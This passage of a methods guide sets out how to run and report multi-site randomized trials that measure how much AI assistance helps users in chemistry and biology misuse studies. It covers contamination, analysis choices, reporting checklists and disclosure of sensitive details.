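Researchers should randomize individuals within each site wherever they can, so that each site has its own control group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring AI skill and subject knowledge first and randomizing within levels of each. This prevents the AI group at a small site from getting most of the experienced users by chance.

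Two groups in the same building can affect each other by sharing advice or, in a laboratory, equipment. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of someone contaminating a laboratory hood and ruining the next users' samples. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested separate schedules for the groups, restricted laptops, network blocks, and an "amnesty" at the end, when people can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. If the groups work at different times, they should swap time slots regularly so that the time of day doesn't also differ between them.

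The interviewees also suggested removing people who break the rules. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead recommends a main analysis that keeps everyone in their assigned group, with an adjustment for rule-breaking as a secondary check. Keeping everyone is safer, especially with several sites. People in the control group who secretly use AI may be more determined than the rest, and a site that monitors closely will catch more of them. Removing them could therefore create a difference between sites that is unrelated to how much AI helps.

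Each site should pilot the whole protocol with a few people who will not join the main study. A pilot can show that almost nobody finishes a task, or that the task cannot distinguish good performance from bad. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* found that its test protocol had "low resolving power". One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed using AI agents as extra pilot participants, which would be an inexpensive way to find faulty instructions. However, agents cannot show whether local staff follow the protocol or how long a novice needs at the bench.

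Each site can send the same test prompts to the model every day of the study. A sudden change in answer length or the number of refusals would suggest that the model or the local software has changed. The central team should also track dropout and AI use in both groups at each site, and decide in advance what levels of either would make it pause the study.

Sites that are keen to take part may not be typical, so organisers should start from a list of eligible sites and record which ones refuse. They should also choose sites whose features, such as equipment and participants' experience, vary independently.

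### What to report

A report on several sites should include:

- the number of people randomized and analysed in each group at each site, with their successes or their mean score and its standard deviation
- the treatment effect at each site, and τ, all with intervals
- a prediction interval if there are enough sites (with fewer than about five, a list of the site effects is usually more informative)
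- a test of whether treatment effects differ between sites, not just outcome levels
- the dates, the model version and settings, and the tools available to the control group at each site
- how much each group used AI, and every departure from the protocol
- which sites declined or withdrew, which ones the organisers excluded, and why
- who graded the answers, whether they knew the site or group, and how often they agreed

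Leaving out one site can change the conclusion. In the invented five-site example at the start, one site found no effect. If the organisers drop that site, perhaps because of a software problem, the average rises from 0.30 to 0.375 and the estimate of τ falls from 0.1 to zero. The prediction interval, which ran from −0.09 to 0.69, now runs from 0.06 to 0.69, so a reader would conclude that AI helps everywhere. Excluding the site may be justified, but readers need the results with and without it to judge.

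Existing guidance covers only part of this list. Medical researchers use the CONSORT checklist. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) updated it after a survey of 317 people and a meeting of 30 experts. The new version has 30 items. It adds the eligibility criteria for sites and a description of the treatment as staff actually delivered it, and it covers changes to the trial after it began. But it requires results for each group, not for each site, and does not require an estimate of τ, so a report could satisfy every item without showing whether the sites agreed.

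Checklists seem useful. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review which found that trials in journals that endorse CONSORT reported 25 of 27 items more completely than trials in other journals, although the endorsing journals may also have been better in other ways.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is closer to what AI researchers need. It covers contamination, agreement between graders, and sharing data on individual participants. It also recommends reporting τ², but defines this as the variance in effects between individual people, not between sites. An ordinary trial cannot measure that variance directly, because each person is observed either with AI or without it. None of the 33 guidelines requires reporting results by site.

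The same guidelines set a stricter threshold for new claims about AI's effects, P < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting an effect then requires a sample about 70% larger. The stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but without a larger sample it makes missing a real effect more likely, which may be the worse mistake in a misuse study. If a study reports the effect and its interval, its conclusion doesn't have to depend on either threshold. The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies.

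The first version of STREAM applies to tests in which a model answers a fixed set of questions about chemistry or biology, and its advice on uplift studies is provisional. Its requirements for graders would still suit an uplift study well. They cover the graders' qualifications, their number, how the developer recruited them and how often they agreed. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) provides a separate checklist for behavioural researchers.

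### When details are hazardous or confidential

Tasks, answers and grading rubrics from a misuse study may be too dangerous to publish, but most of the items listed above are not. A report can call the tasks A, B and C, give the sites code numbers, and still include every sample size, effect and interval. Other researchers need only the effect and standard error from each site to recalculate τ or combine the results with those of another study.

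*Beam Model Technical Report* shows that even grading can be partly disclosed without revealing any dangerous biology. It reports that the rubric's 14 indicators made up 80% of the score and progress through the stages of the protocol made up the other 20%. It also reports that one expert applied the rubric to each participant's work, so readers know there was no second grader to compare with the first.

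When details must stay secret, McCaslin and colleagues recommend sharing them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from that body. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied this rule when it scored developers' reports, counting details withheld for security as reported if a third party had vouched for them. In a study with several sites, the statement should confirm specific facts, such as how many sites took part and whether the analysis followed the plan, because a general endorsement would be much less useful. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also suggested advisory boards and tiered access, which would let approved researchers see more than the public.

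When the success rates themselves are sensitive, the organisers could publish standardized effects and τ but withhold the outcome levels, or publish only whether the result crossed a threshold they set in advance. The second option may be enough for one decision, but it prevents anyone from combining the study's results with those of later studies.

A company or host institution may want to withhold an unwelcome result for commercial reasons. Paskov and colleagues report one interviewee's suggestion to secure the right to publish by contract, but note that this depends on researchers' bargaining power. In a study with several sites, a partner that blocks its own results can change the average and τ for the whole study. All partners should therefore agree on publication before randomization, and an independent body should hold the results from every site.
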